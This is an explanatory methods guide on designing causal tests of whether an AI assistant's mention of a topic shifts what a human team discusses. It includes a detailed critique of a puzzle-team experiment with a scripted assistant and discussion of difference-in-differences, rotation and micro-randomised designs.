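# Does an AI system's mention of a topic redirect what a group discusses? How to design, run and judge a causal test

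## The question and the basic ideas

Some AI assistants now take part in group conversations without waiting for a question. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2024) mentions virtual assistants that post reminders and summaries in Microsoft Teams group chats, and similar ones in Slack channels. Their messages may change what the group talks about, whether or not anyone intends it.

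Suppose a product team has six open issues: a supplier contract, the price, the launch date, a software bug, a vacancy and an office move. Twenty minutes into a meeting, an AI assistant says that the supplier contract is still unsigned. The team mentions the contract nine times in the next ten minutes, up from four in the previous ten. The assistant may have redirected the meeting, but the contract may have been next on the agenda anyway, or the assistant may have picked it because two people had just started discussing it.

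To show that the assistant caused the extra talk, we would have to know what this team would have discussed in the same ten minutes if the assistant had said nothing. Nobody can observe that, so the main task is to find a good substitute for it.

### Terms

A *referent* is the particular thing people are talking about, whatever words they use for it. For example, "the contract", "the Acme deal" and "that thing legal is sitting on" can all name the same referent. "Topic" means the same as "referent" here. An *AI mention* is one occasion when the AI names a referent where the group can hear or read it. It is the treatment in the causal test, like the drug in a medical trial. A meeting can contain several AI mentions. A *segment* is a stretch of conversation between two set points, usually one AI mention and the next.

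*Collective attention* is what a group is jointly focused on at a given time. *Collective Attention and Collective Intelligence* (Woolley, Chow and colleagues, 2022) defines it more fully for teams, as the quality and coordination of members' focus. Quality means that people give the team's work their undivided attention, and coordination means that they attend to the same things at the same time. Researchers in other fields use the term more loosely, for example to mean the number of people who view or share an article.

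Counting mentions of a topic in a transcript only partly measures a group's attention to it. The count rises when a team discusses a contract, whether or not two of its five members are reading e-mail. But talk leaves a timestamped record, so researchers can see what came before and after an AI system's mention of the topic.

*Direct engagement* is people addressing the AI or exchanging turns with it. *Spillover* is the AI's effect on talk between humans outside those exchanges. If a team member asks the assistant which contract clause is causing a delay and the assistant answers, talk about the contract increases, but only through direct engagement. An assistant that asks follow-up questions can raise the count for a topic by prolonging its own conversation, so that count is weak evidence of what colleagues discuss among themselves. Riedl and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiment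 with 20 puzzle-solving teams by using an assistant that played recorded clues and that participants could not answer. When two colleagues argue with each other about whether the assistant is right, their argument counts as spillover because they are not addressing the assistant, though a sceptic could reasonably want it counted separately.

### Attention, wording and belief

An AI system's mention of a topic might change what a group talks about, which words it uses, or what its members believe. People often confuse these effects, but one can occur without the others. For example, after an assistant mentions "the supplier agreement", a team might spend twice as long discussing that contract but still call it "the Acme deal" and leave the meeting no more worried about it than before.

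Something similar happened in the puzzle experiment. *Collective Attention in Human-AI Teams* (Zvelebilova, Savage and Riedl, 2024), the first version of the paper on that experiment, describes a team that heard a clue about a "quadruple bypass" rule. A member worked out that this was what the team had been calling "heartbreak" or "heart". The team trusted its assistant but kept using its own words. Searching the transcript for the assistant's phrase would therefore have missed the team's discussion of the subject.

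Attention and wording need different measures. The researcher measures attention by counting every mention of the referent, whatever words people use, and measures wording by the share of those mentions that use the AI's term. If talk about the contract goes from four mentions to nine and nobody ever says "supplier agreement", attention has risen by five mentions and the wording measure is still zero. A team may also adopt the AI's word for something without discussing it any more or less than before.

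Beliefs are harder to infer from a transcript. A group may spend ten minutes on a suggestion because everyone thinks it is wrong. Researchers generally have to ask people what they believe, and the choice of question matters. In *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*, Anand, King and colleagues (2025) report four experiments on crime, the economy, the environment and gender equity, run with a major media outlet. Editorial decisions had large effects on what readers knew but roughly none, at least in the short term, on their political attitudes and policy preferences. The participants were news readers, not teams with an assistant, so the effect sizes do not carry over, but an effect on one outcome is still weak evidence of an effect on another.

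The puzzle experiment also included a survey of "shared mental models", meaning the common picture that team members have of their work. The researchers scored how closely teammates' answers agreed. This score doesn't measure whether teammates believed the assistant, since they could all agree that it was useless.

### Why before and after is not enough

Write *Y*(1) for the number of times the team mentions the contract in the ten minutes after the assistant names it, and *Y*(0) for the number of times it would have done so in the same ten minutes without the AI mention. The effect of the AI mention is

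*Y*(1) − *Y*(0).

In the example, *Y*(1) is 9. *Y*(0) is the *counterfactual*, the outcome in the course of events that did not happen. A before-and-after comparison uses the earlier count, 4, as *Y*(0), which gives an effect of 5. That is right only if the count would otherwise have stayed at 4. If the contract was next on the agenda and would have come up nine times regardless, the effect is zero and the transcript looks the same.

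The other problem is that the assistant chooses which topic to mention. Suppose the supplier sends an anxious e-mail at minute 19. The assistant, which has access to the inbox, mentions the contract. The team members have seen the e-mail too, and they start discussing the contract. This is *confounding*, in which some other factor, here the e-mail, influences both the treatment and the outcome and so produces a link between them that the treatment did not cause. The better an assistant is at judging what is relevant, the more often it will mention topics that already matter to the group, and the greater its apparent influence will be. An assistant that chose topics at random would be much easier to study, because events like the e-mail would not affect its choice.

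Riedl and colleagues defend their use of a scripted assistant by arguing that an autonomous one would have shaped the conversation together with the team, making it hard to tell which part of the change came from the AI. They accept that scripting makes the result harder to generalise to assistants that respond to the team.

The difficulty remains when the topics are neglected ones. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025), a bot joined ten-minute online discussions about AI in healthcare. At minutes two, five and eight, it put forward arguments that the group had not yet made. The number of times the group has made such an argument starts at zero, so it can only rise. Some of those arguments would surely have come up by minute ten without the bot, but someone comparing counts from before and after would credit the bot with all of them.

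That study avoids this problem through *random assignment*, meaning that the researchers let chance decide which discussion groups had the bot. The first of its two experiments had 1,786 participants. Chance is unrelated to how talkative a group is, what its members already think or which arguments they were about to make. Over many groups such differences even out, so the groups without the bot show, on average, what would have happened in the other groups without it. With only a handful of groups, the two sets can easily differ by chance.

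In the meeting example, an experimenter could randomise either which teams hear the assistant or which of the six issues it names. In the first design, the teams that do the same task with no AI mention are the *silent arm*, and comparing them with the other teams gives the effect of having the assistant speak. The second design gives the effect of naming one issue rather than another, such as the contract rather than the office move. The bot experiment used the first design. Its comparison between groups is sound for the bot as a whole, but the bot chose each argument based on what the group had left out, so the random assignment does not by itself isolate the effect of any single argument.

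Each contribution to a conversation also shapes what comes next, so an observed discussion is only one of many that could have unfolded. Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026), in *AI-human hybrid conversations*, call this path dependence. Researchers cannot rerun the same meeting with the assistant silent. If the assistant mentions a topic at minute 20 and again at minute 30, the team has already been exposed to the first mention when it hears the second. The counterfactual for the second mention is therefore the same meeting with the first mention but without the second.

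### One subtraction

When every group hears the AI, or when there are few groups, other topics can serve as a comparison. In the segment after the assistant names the contract, the other five issues are *control topics*, which are topics the AI did not mention in that segment. The same people discuss them over the same minutes, so if the meeting simply gets livelier, talk about them should increase too.

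Suppose the control topics go from 4 mentions each to 6 on average.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic the AI mentioned | 4 | 9 | +5 |
| Control topics, on average | 4 | 6 | +2 |

*Difference-in-differences* is the change in talk about the mentioned topic minus the change over the same time in talk about the control topics:

(9 − 4) − (6 − 4) = 5 − 2 = 3.

Based on the control topics, we would expect mentions of the contract to rise from 4 to 6 without the assistant. They rose to 9, so the estimate is three extra mentions.

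The estimate assumes that, without the AI mention, talk about the contract would have changed by as much as talk about the other issues did. Economists call this assumption parallel trends. It can hold when the whole meeting speeds up or slows down, but it fails when the supplier's e-mail raises talk about the contract and not about the office move. A responsive assistant can therefore produce a large estimate without having any influence. The AI mention may also affect the control topics, because meetings are short and time spent on the contract is taken from something else. If the other issues would have reached 7 mentions each without the extra talk about the contract, the right subtraction is 5 minus 3, and the estimate of 3 is too high by one.

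In a real study, researchers repeat this subtraction across many teams, topics and segments and use a regression to combine the results.

*Fixed effects* are regression terms that remove every constant difference between groups, topics or segments, such as one team being talkative or one issue being everybody's favourite. They cannot remove the effect of something that changes for one topic in one team at one moment, such as the supplier's e-mail.

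*Clustered standard errors* account for remarks from the same team being related, which means that a hundred remarks from one team provide less information than one remark from each of a hundred teams. They do not change the estimate, but they usually increase the uncertainty around it.

### Where the question comes from

Media researchers faced this problem long before AI assistants joined meetings. In *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, McCombs and Shaw drew on the political scientist Bernard Cohen's remark that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". During the 1968 US presidential campaign, they asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most, and compared the answers with coverage in the newspapers, magazines and broadcasts that served the town. The correlation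 between the media's emphasis on issues in major stories and the voters' emphasis on them was 0.967.

McCombs and Shaw did not take this as proof, because voters and journalists might both have been reacting to the same events, or the media might have been matching what their audience already cared about. The same two problems arise in the product meeting, where the topic may have been due to come up anyway, or the assistant may have picked a topic the team was already discussing. McCombs and Shaw thought both explanations unlikely in their case. Few voters saw a candidate in person, so the news was almost their only view of the campaign, and earlier studies had found that journalists and audiences differ sharply over what is newsworthy. That argument does not apply to a team, whose members know their own agenda at first hand. Decades later, King, Schneer and White (2017) addressed the problem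 in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* with an experiment in which news outlets published articles at randomly chosen times.

The idea of attention as something a group shares comes from research on teams. Woolley and colleagues studied it in 146 teams by looking at when people spoke together, took turns or interrupted. These patterns show how well members coordinate but not what they are talking about, which is what matters when studying the effect of an AI's mention of a topic.

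The interest in wording comes from psychology. *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog* (Brennan, 1996) reports that people in separate conversations chose the same term for the same everyday object only about 10% of the time, while two people who keep discussing an object settle on shared terms, as people also do with machines. In an experiment with a simulated speech system, when the system used a different word from the user's without comment, users adopted its word 58% of the time, against 46 to 52% in comparable conversations between people. One proposed reason is that users expect a computer to be inflexible and want to avoid errors. That reason applies much less when colleagues are talking to each other and the assistant cannot respond, so if they still adopt its words, there is probably another explanation.

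## The puzzle-team experiment: a scripted assistant and 20 human teams

There are two accounts of the puzzle experiment. Zvelebilova and colleagues described it on its own in July 2024. Riedl and colleagues included it as Study 2, after an experiment with customer-service chatbots, in a paper they revised in March 2026 and published that April in *ACM Transactions on Computer-Human Interaction*. The main results are the same in both accounts, but some details differ, and a few of those differences affect how to interpret the numbers.

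### The puzzle and the assistant

The researchers recruited 69 people in the Northeast United States through flyers, e-mail lists and word of mouth, and paid them $20 an hour. Their average age was 21.7. They worked over video calls in 20 teams of three or four, because the researchers scheduled four people for each session and went ahead if at least three turned up.

Each team had 40 minutes to work on a pattern-finding puzzle. As Lorch and Teague explain in *Cursed Treasure*, a treasure can carry any of five curses, each with a short rule that determines which treasures have it. Solvers get 24 treasures labelled with their curses and try to work out the rules. The octopus curse, for example, applies when none of the gems in a chest touch each other. The other four involve a computer hex, a quadruple bypass, a duel and the loss of an eye. Each curse has a symbol that people can describe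 in many ways, so team members have to agree on names before they can work together. The puzzle is hard, and most teams did not find all the rules.

The assistant appeared on the call as a black screen with the name "AI Puzzle Master". An experimenter introduced it as an AI assistant that could offer helpful information, and teams learned from the instructions that they would receive clues but could not request them. The assistant played recorded clues at set times, roughly every five to seven minutes.

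The researchers combined two versions of the clues with two voices and randomly assigned five teams to each of the four combinations. A helpful clue pointed towards the rule without giving it away, for example by linking the octopus rule to the separation between the gems. The unhelpful version linked it to the sizes of the gems, which are irrelevant. Zvelebilova and colleagues called this condition "wrong" and described its clues as false. The 2026 account calls it "unhelpful" and describes the clues as related to the task but useless for finding the rule, and some of them as incorrect. Nobody told the teams that the clues' quality varied.

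A female voice actor recorded the human voice, and a text-to-speech program produced the robotic one. The researchers played the robotic voice to 400 online workers to check that it sounded artificial, and the workers consistently rated it as non-human.

Because the assistant could not respond, it no longer met most researchers' definition of an AI teammate. But all teams in a condition heard the same words in the same order on the same schedule, so each clue could count as a separate treatment. There was no equivalent of the supplier's e-mail in the product meeting, which prompted both the assistant and the team. The paper also defended this design on the grounds that AI systems still had too little autonomy to be real team members, which was a better reason in 2024 than it is now.

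The trial randomised only the assistant's voice and the quality of its clues, so random assignment supports only comparisons between one kind of assistant and another. Every team heard clues in the same order, so chance did not decide which topic came up when. The claim that a clue redirects conversation therefore rests on non-randomised comparisons within teams, between topics and over time.

### Team 18

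Team 18 had three members and an unhelpful assistant with a human voice. For the first fifteen minutes they compared chests and referred to the gems seven times, always as "diamonds". Nobody mentioned the computer hex. At 15:07 the first clue played, a misleading one about the computer hex that also contained the word "gems". The team started discussing the computer hex and got confused because they could not see the pattern the clue suggested. They referred to the gems eight more times before the next clue, each time saying "gem" instead of "diamond".

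The second clue, at 20:07, was about the sizes of the gems. It contradicted a pattern the team had begun to notice, and one member suggested that the clues were there to throw them off. Another replied, "we have to trust the Puzzle Master." The fourth clue, at 30:07, was about the duel, and the suspicion came up again after it. For the rest of the session the team switched between "duel" and "sword". They ran out of time before finishing the puzzle.

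The assistant may well have caused the change of topic at 15:07, but the team had five rules to find and had not yet discussed this one, so they would have had to get to it eventually. The clue plausibly changed when they discussed it. It is harder to argue that the team would have switched from "diamond" to "gem" anyway, although "gem" is an ordinary word and at least one other team used it before hearing any clue.

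Team 18 is also just one of 20 teams, and the authors chose it as an illustration. Their other example, Team 19, had a helpful assistant with a robotic voice. That team kept saying "heartbreak" for the quadruple bypass, and "pirate" or "pirate eye" after a clue about the "eye patch".

### From transcripts to a regression

The researchers transcribed the recordings, and a single coder marked every reference to seven tracked referents, whatever words the speaker used. Five were core referents, one for each curse, and two were peripheral, the gems and the symbols. The assistant mentioned gems in several clues but never mentioned symbols. The wording analysis has 1,995 observations for the core referents, about 100 per team, and 713 for the peripheral ones.

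The researchers measured wording as a running share. With each mention of a referent, they updated the proportion of mentions so far that used the AI's term. Because earlier mentions still count, the share lags behind a change in wording. Team 18 said "diamond" seven times and then "gem" eight times, so its share for gems would have risen from 0 to 8/15, or 0.53, by the second clue, although everyone had switched completely.

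Zvelebilova and colleagues gave the regression equation for wording as follows. The letters in brackets show whether a quantity varies by referent (o, for "object"), by team (g, for "group") or by segment (s).

EntrainmentOnAI(o,g,s) = β₁ After(o,g,s) + β₂ After(o,g,s) × AIQuality(g) + β₃ ObjectMentions(o,g) + β₄ ElapsedTime(o,g) + α(o) + α(g) + α(s) + ε(o,g,s)

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| EntrainmentOnAI | The outcome: the running share of mentions that use the AI's term |
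| After | 1 if the mention comes after the AI's clue about that referent, 0 if it comes before |
| AIQuality | 1 if the team had the helpful assistant, 0 if not |
| After × AIQuality | How much the effect of a clue differs between helpful and unhelpful assistants |
| ObjectMentions | The count of mentions of the referent |
| ElapsedTime | Minutes elapsed |
| α(o), α(g), α(s) | Fixed effects for referents, teams and segments |
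| ε | Whatever the other terms leave unexplained |

AIQuality does not appear on its own because each team's assistant was either helpful or unhelpful throughout, and the team fixed effect already absorbs anything constant about a team. The coefficient of interest is β₁, which is the effect for only one type of assistant when the equation includes the interaction. As the equation defines AIQuality, that type is the unhelpful assistant, but the published estimates use the reverse coding, so their β₁ is the effect of a helpful clue. Other versions of the equation replace AIQuality with the voice or with all four conditions. Standard errors are clustered by team.

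For a clue about the pirate curse, for example, the change in the team's use of "octopus" over the same minutes serves as a control.

### What the teams talked about

For attention, the authors say they used the same model with a different outcome, a yes-or-no variable for whether a tracked mention is about the topic of the AI's clue. The coefficient was 0.35 (*p* < 0.001), so a result this large would be very unlikely if the clues made no difference and the model's assumptions held.

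Zvelebilova and colleagues also compared raw counts and found that talk about a referent rose after the AI mentioned it "in every instance". This probably means that the total across teams rose for every referent, not that talk rose after every clue in every team. They found no significant difference among the four conditions. A misleading clue in a synthetic voice apparently drew attention to its topic too. Team 18's confusion over the computer hex suggests that this happens because people can spend a long time discussing a clue that makes no sense. But each condition had only five teams, and the paper gives no estimates of the differences, so a fairly large gap between conditions could have gone unnoticed.

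The direction of the result is believable. The teams had a hard puzzle and little time, so they were very likely to discuss clues from an official-sounding source. Riedl and colleagues caution that their participants had to deal with an AI as part of the task, and that the results do not show how often AI influences people in ordinary settings. The extra talk was between people, but it could still include remarks such as "it said the octopus is about size", which repeat a clue without taking the discussion any further. For the puzzle teams, Riedl and colleagues do not report separating such remarks from the rest of the talk.

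### How large was the effect?

This is hard to answer, despite the small *p*-value. The 2024 account adds that teams were 1.5 times as likely to discuss what the AI had mentioned. Because the model is linear and the outcome is yes-or-no, 0.35 most naturally means a rise of 35 percentage points in the probability that a mention concerns the AI's topic. These two figures cannot describe the same thing. An increase of 0.35 multiplies a probability by 1.5 only if the probability starts at 0.70, so 70% of the tracked mentions before a clue would already have been about the clue's topic, and 105% afterwards. Rounding in the 1.5 could bring the 105% down to just below 100%, but that is no more plausible.

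With five curses to discuss, a baseline probability of around 0.20 is more likely. Adding 0.35 would bring it to 0.55, which is 2.75 times as high, so the 1.5 is probably a ratio of something else, perhaps of average counts. If the regression were logistic, 0.35 would mean that the odds rose by a factor of 1.42, which is closer to 1.5, but the paper describes the model as the same one used for wording, which is linear. The paper reports neither the baseline probability nor a standard error for the 0.35.

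They also describe the 1.5 in two ways. In the introduction it compares objects the AI mentioned with objects it did not mention, and in the results it compares the segment after the AI's mention with other segments. These comparisons can give different numbers. Suppose that in the segment after the octopus clue, the teams mention the octopus six times and each of the other curses three times, and that they mention the octopus four times in an average other segment. Talk about the octopus after the clue is then 1.5 times as frequent as in other segments, but twice as frequent as talk about each other curse.

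The comparison over time also depends on how the researchers handled segment length. In Team 18, the first clue came after fifteen minutes and the next one five minutes later. The opening segment was therefore three times as long as the one that followed, which left more time for mentions of any topic. The researchers do not say whether they compared counts per minute, which would correct for this, or counts per segment. If they used counts per segment without adjusting for length, the 1.5 could be too low. The 2026 results still include the 0.35 but not the 1.5.

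A more serious ambiguity concerns the variable After. In the wording equation, it is 1 for any mention that comes after the clue about that referent. If the attention analysis used the same definition and counted a mention as a match when it concerned the most recent clue, After would be 1 for every match, because a team cannot match a clue it has not yet heard. The coefficient would then tend to be positive even if the assistant had no influence, so zero would no longer be the right benchmark.

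The sensible alternative is to compare the share of mentions that concerned each clue's topic in the segments on either side of that clue. The 0.35 would then be a real change from before to after. This better fits the paper's description of comparing segments "right before" and "right after" each clue, and is probably the calculation used, but the equation as printed is not clear enough to confirm it.

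Another, smaller problem with reusing the model is that it controls for ObjectMentions. That control is reasonable when the outcome is wording, but when the outcome is attention, the number of mentions is part of what the clue is supposed to change. A clue that gets a team talking about the octopus raises the count for the octopus, so holding that count constant can distort the estimate and may remove some of the effect.

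The numbers of topics and clues are also inconsistent. Lorch and Teague list five curses, five milestones with one clue each, and five core referents. But their method section describes six AI interventions, each comparing one affected term with five unaffected ones, which requires six terms. The regressions use seven segments, as six clues dividing the conversation would produce. The 2026 appendix counts eight referents in one passage (six curses plus gems and symbols), but soon afterwards returns to five core referents and two peripheral ones.

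A sixth clue doesn't seem to fit Team 18's timings. The team's first, second and fourth clues came at 15:07, 20:07 and 30:07. If clues kept coming every five minutes, the sixth would have come at 40:07, just after the 40-minute task ended. The recording's clock may have started before the task did, or one of the six interventions may not have been about a curse. Without the data, a reader cannot tell exactly which comparisons produced the 0.35.

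The clue may still have had an effect. The raw counts, which don't depend on the regression, also rose. But there is no trustworthy estimate of the effect's size, such as "the clue added four mentions in the next five minutes", to use in planning another study.

### Which words they used

For core referents, the share of mentions using the AI's term rose by 0.06 (six percentage points) after the relevant clue, with *p* below 0.01. The rise varied a good deal between conditions. The second column below adds the reported differences to the estimate for the human-sounding, helpful assistant.

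| Assistant | Change in use of the AI's core terms | Reported difference from the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Human voice, helpful | +0.15 | |
| Human voice, unhelpful | +0.11 | −0.04, not significant |
| Robotic voice, helpful | +0.06 | −0.09, *p* < 0.01 |
| Robotic voice, unhelpful | −0.01 | −0.16, *p* < 0.05 |

Teams with a robotic, unhelpful assistant therefore hardly moved towards its core terms. As far as the study could detect, though, their clues drew attention to the topics about as well as other teams' clues did.

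Zvelebilova and colleagues conclude that a human-sounding voice predicts the adoption of words better than the quality of the help does, but the evidence for that ranking is thin. In separate models, a robotic voice lowered adoption by 0.11 (standard error 0.04) and unhelpful clues lowered it by 0.08 (standard error 0.05). Only the first difference was significant, but the two estimates are too close, given their standard errors, to establish which effect is larger.

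For the peripheral referents, the pattern reversed. Use of the AI's terms fell by 0.16 with a helpful assistant and rose by about 0.11 with an unhelpful one, a difference of 0.27. The authors suggest that teams with bad clues were so busy working out what was wrong with them that they picked up incidental words like "gem" without noticing. That is possible, but they did not measure how busy or distracted anyone was. Another possible explanation is that people who argue over a bad clue quote it more, and the clue contains the word "gems".

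The peripheral results cover only two referents, and the assistant never mentioned one of them, the symbols, so it is unclear what counted as the AI's term for it. The text of the 2024 account also reports a *p*-value below 0.01 for the fall of 0.16, while the table reports only that it is below 0.05. The standard error of 0.07 supports the table. The authors' summary says that all teams adopted the AI's language, on either core or peripheral terms, but averages for groups of teams cannot show that every team did.

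### Trust and membership

In a questionnaire after the task, participants rated the unhelpful assistant as significantly less trustworthy and less intelligent than the helpful one. The voice made no significant difference to trust. Overall, 77% of participants disagreed that the assistant was part of their team, and 93% disagreed that it was a leader. In the robotic, unhelpful condition, these figures were 93% and 96%.

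The authors infer that the assistant's influence did not depend on trust or on being accepted as a teammate. The inference about acceptance seems fair because the answers were so lopsided. The one about trust is less certain because they asked only once, at the end. Team 18 became suspicious at the second clue and may have taken the first in good faith. A team that trusted the assistant for twenty minutes and then stopped would give it a low score afterwards, even if most of the redirection happened while they still trusted it. Asking for ratings after each clue would show whether discussion still followed the clues once trust was gone, but it would interrupt the conversation.

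The questionnaire also supplied the scores for shared mental models. Agreement between teammates was strongest with the robotic, unhelpful assistant and weakest with the human-sounding, unhelpful one. The paper's explanation is that a team can easily treat an unhelpful assistant with a robotic voice as an outsider, which brings the team together, while one that sounds human is harder to exclude. The statistics need checking, because the reported F(3,65) = 5.5 corresponds to a *p* of about 0.002, not the reported 0.041. The 65 degrees of freedom also mean that the test treated the 69 participants as independent, although agreement is a property of a team and there were only 20 teams.

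Pronoun counts showed a similar pattern, with teams averaging 297 in the robotic, unhelpful condition and 223 in the human-sounding, unhelpful one. In 2024 the authors only described these counts because they said they had too few teams for a useful statistical test. In 2026, Riedl and colleagues listed them as evidence of a causal effect on social cohesion. The counts come from the same 20 teams, and more pronouns could also mean that a team simply talked more.

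## Deciding what the AI mentions and when

Before a session starts, the researchers have to decide how to choose which topics the AI mentions and when. They can let the AI choose, write one script for every group, or choose at random. This decision determines what else, besides the AI's mention, could explain a rise in discussion of a topic.

A responsive assistant that picks its own topics gives the weakest evidence, because whatever led it to mention a topic may also have led the team to discuss it. Better records help only a little. The assistant's choice depends on its input and some randomness in how the model generates text, so comparing moments with identical inputs would remove the confounding. But the input includes the whole conversation so far, and no two meetings share one. A researcher who still had the same model could instead replay each input a hundred times, count how often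 the model named the contract, and compare moments with similar counts. If the count were 97, the model would have named something else at very few of those moments.

### One script for every group

A recording cannot react to the supplier's e-mail, so a fixed script removes that problem, but the timing of the clue is still a problem. Team 18 heard the octopus clue at 20:07, and the other teams heard it at the same place in the order. If teams tend to reach the octopus curse about twenty minutes in anyway, they will talk about the curse more after the clue even if everybody ignores the clue.

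Researchers can easily create this coincidence by accident. Riedl and colleagues gave their teams instructions that included a promise to "reveal clues to you as you progress through the challenge". Anyone writing such clues would be inclined to put them in the order teams need them.

Take a simplified puzzle with three curses and three segments. The hex clue opens segment 1, the octopus clue opens segment 2 and the duel clue opens segment 3. Suppose that the clues have no effect at all, and that teams left alone would work through the curses in this same order. An average team's mentions might then look like this, with the topic of each segment's clue in bold:

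| | Segment 1 | Segment 2 | Segment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer hex | **8** | 4 | 4 |
| Octopus | 4 | **8** | 4 |
| Duel | 4 | 4 | **8** |

Each curse and each segment gets 16 mentions in total, so topic and segment fixed effects remove nothing. The regression compares the bold cells, which average 8 mentions, with the others, which average 4, and estimates an effect of 4 mentions per clue, although the true effect is zero.

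The before-and-after version does worse. From segment 1 to segment 2, mentions of the octopus rise from 4 to 8. Average mentions of the two control topics fall from 6 to 4, because the team has moved on from the hex. Difference-in-differences gives 4 − (−2) = 6.

The coincidence is specific to the octopus in segment 2, so neither a topic effect nor a segment effect captures it. A researcher could add a separate term for every pair of topic and segment, but under a fixed script the octopus clue always opens segment 2, so the term for that pair would absorb the clue's effect along with the coincidence. Recruiting more teams wouldn't help either, because with 20,000 teams the estimate would still be 4, with a tiny standard error.

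The puzzle result may still be right. Team 18 had not mentioned the computer hex in fifteen minutes and took it up when the clue played, which looks more like a response than a coincidence. A minute-by-minute count of mentions across all 20 teams would be more convincing, because a clue should produce a jump just after it plays, while teams that reach a topic on their own would do so at different times.

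Varying the timing at random would be better still. If the octopus clue plays at minute 14 in some teams and minute 26 in others, a jump that the clue causes should move with it. King, Schneer and White randomized the timing of news articles for this purpose. The puzzle clues seem to have played at similar times across teams. Team 19 heard its third clue at 24:34, about midway between Team 18's second and fourth.

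### Rotating the order

Under rotation, groups hear the same clues in different orders, and chance decides which group gets which order. Three scripts are enough to put every clue in every position:

| | Segment 1 | Segment 2 | Segment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script A | Hex | Octopus | Duel |
| Script B | Octopus | Duel | Hex |
| Script C | Duel | Hex | Octopus |

Only the teams with script A now hear the octopus clue at the start of segment 2. If clues have no effect, all teams mention the octopus 8 times in that segment, and the comparison correctly shows no difference between scripts. If the clue adds three mentions, the script A teams reach 11 while the others stay at 8. The regression can also include a term for every pair of topic and segment, because teams now differ in whether they heard the clue for a given pair.

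The comparison is imperfect because Script B teams heard the octopus clue in segment 1. By segment 2 they may still be arguing about it, or may have solved it and moved on. Script C teams make a better comparison because they have not heard the clue yet. Medical researchers face the same difficulty in crossover trials, where each patient receives several treatments in turn, so they usually leave a "washout" period for one treatment to wear off before the next. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (Louie, Converse and colleagues, 2026) lists the need for a washout period as a drawback of crossover designs, along with the assumption that the patient's underlying condition stays stable. A puzzle session can't meet either requirement, because teams can't be made to forget a clue between segments and they keep learning about the puzzle as they work.

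The order of neighbouring clues matters too. In these three scripts the octopus clue never comes directly after the duel clue, so if the duel clue leaves teams confused, the octopus clue avoids the immediate effect of that confusion. Using all six possible orders fixes this. With five curses there are 120 possible orders, so the simplest method is to draw one at random for each team.

Rotation also leaves displacement in the estimate. While script A teams hear about the octopus, script C teams hear about the hex, which may take time away from discussing the octopus. Suppose this lowers script C teams' octopus mentions from 8 to 7. The comparison with script A then gives 11 − 7 = 4, although the octopus clue added only 3. The 4 correctly measures the effect of naming the octopus instead of the hex. Measuring the effect of naming the octopus instead of saying nothing requires some groups in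 which the AI says nothing.

### A fresh draw at every speaking point

One way to include silence is to randomize again each time the AI could speak. In the three-curse puzzle, the software could draw the hex, the octopus, the duel or silence, each with a probability of one quarter. At the second speaking point, teams that drew the octopus would mention it 11 times on average in the next segment, compared with 8 times for teams that drew silence and 7 for teams that drew the hex. Comparing each group with the silent one separates the octopus clue's effect (3 more mentions) from the displacement caused by the hex clue (1 fewer).

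This is a *micro-randomised trial*, a design developed for health apps. *Sample Size Calculations for Micro-randomized Trials in mHealth* (2015) proposed it for testing prompts that a phone might send hundreds or thousands of times. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2021) describes a typical case, HeartSteps, which tested activity prompts. Five times a day for 42 days, the app suggested a walk with probability 0.30, suggested breaking up sitting time with probability 0.30, or sent nothing with probability 0.40. The app did not randomise if the person was driving, was already walking, or had switched the prompts off.

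A meeting assistant needs a similar rule, such as never interrupting somebody mid-sentence. The software has to apply the rule before the draw. If it draws the octopus clue first and then drops it because the team is busy with the duel, the teams that hear the clue will be the less busy ones, and the comparison will no longer be random.

The trial by Louie and colleagues had a version of this problem. After each practice session with a simulated patient, 25 psychotherapy students each got one of four review activities, chosen at random with equal probability. A software fault sometimes kept the prompt from appearing in two of the four activities. The researchers treated those sessions as unavailable in one analysis and included every session in another. The second analysis is safer because dropping sessions after randomization, and from only some conditions, can introduce systematic differences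 between the conditions.

Their trial shows that repeated draws can work with few people. Students had a median of seven draws over five weeks. The activity that combined AI feedback with reflection on individual remarks scored 1.29 points higher on a seven-point usefulness scale than the basic activity (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 2.29), but students rated only 91 of their 171 practice sessions. A 40-minute puzzle session allows perhaps six draws, compared with 210 in HeartSteps, so a study of conversations still needs many groups.

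Lin and Qian (2026), in *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome*, work out the mathematics for trials with several kinds of message plus silence. Their outcome is yes or no, such as whether a team discusses the octopus at all in the next segment. If *Y*(*k*) is that outcome when the AI names topic *k*, and *Y*(0) is the outcome when it stays silent, the effect is

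log( E[*Y*(*k*)] / E[*Y*(0)] ),

where E means the average over the moments at which the AI was free to speak. If 60% of teams discuss the octopus after the clue and 40% do so after silence, the ratio is 1.5 and its logarithm is about 0.41. For counts, a plain difference between the two averages is easier to read.

These averages include teams with different earlier draws. An octopus clue at minute 20 follows silence in some teams and two other clues in others. Earlier clues don't bias the comparison, because the teams that draw the octopus and the teams that draw silence have similar histories on average. But the estimate depends on how the trial ran. If the AI speaks at three of every four opportunities, teams may learn to ignore it, and the estimate describes an AI that talks that much. Lin and Qian also point out that this effect does not compare an AI that always speaks with one that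 never does.

Two more of their conditions matter for meetings. The software must record the probability used for each draw, because the probabilities can change. If the AI names each topic only once, the octopus has a one-in-four chance at the first draw but a one-in-three chance at the second if the hex was drawn first. The analysis then has to weight the observations to account for these changes.

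The method also assumes that one participant's draw does not affect another's outcome. Lin and Qian say this assumption may fail in a social network, and it certainly fails in a meeting, where everybody hears the same mention. The whole group therefore has to count as a single participant.

### Groups that never hear the AI

A silent arm, in which the AI gives no clues, shows the effect of having the AI speak at all. It also corrects the problem with a fixed script, because it measures how often teams mention each topic without clues. If some teams work on the three-curse puzzle in silent arms, they produce the natural counts in the first table, including 8 mentions of the octopus in segment 2. Teams with the script make 11, and subtracting 8 gives the correct effect of 3 mentions, even though every scripted team heard the clues in the same order.

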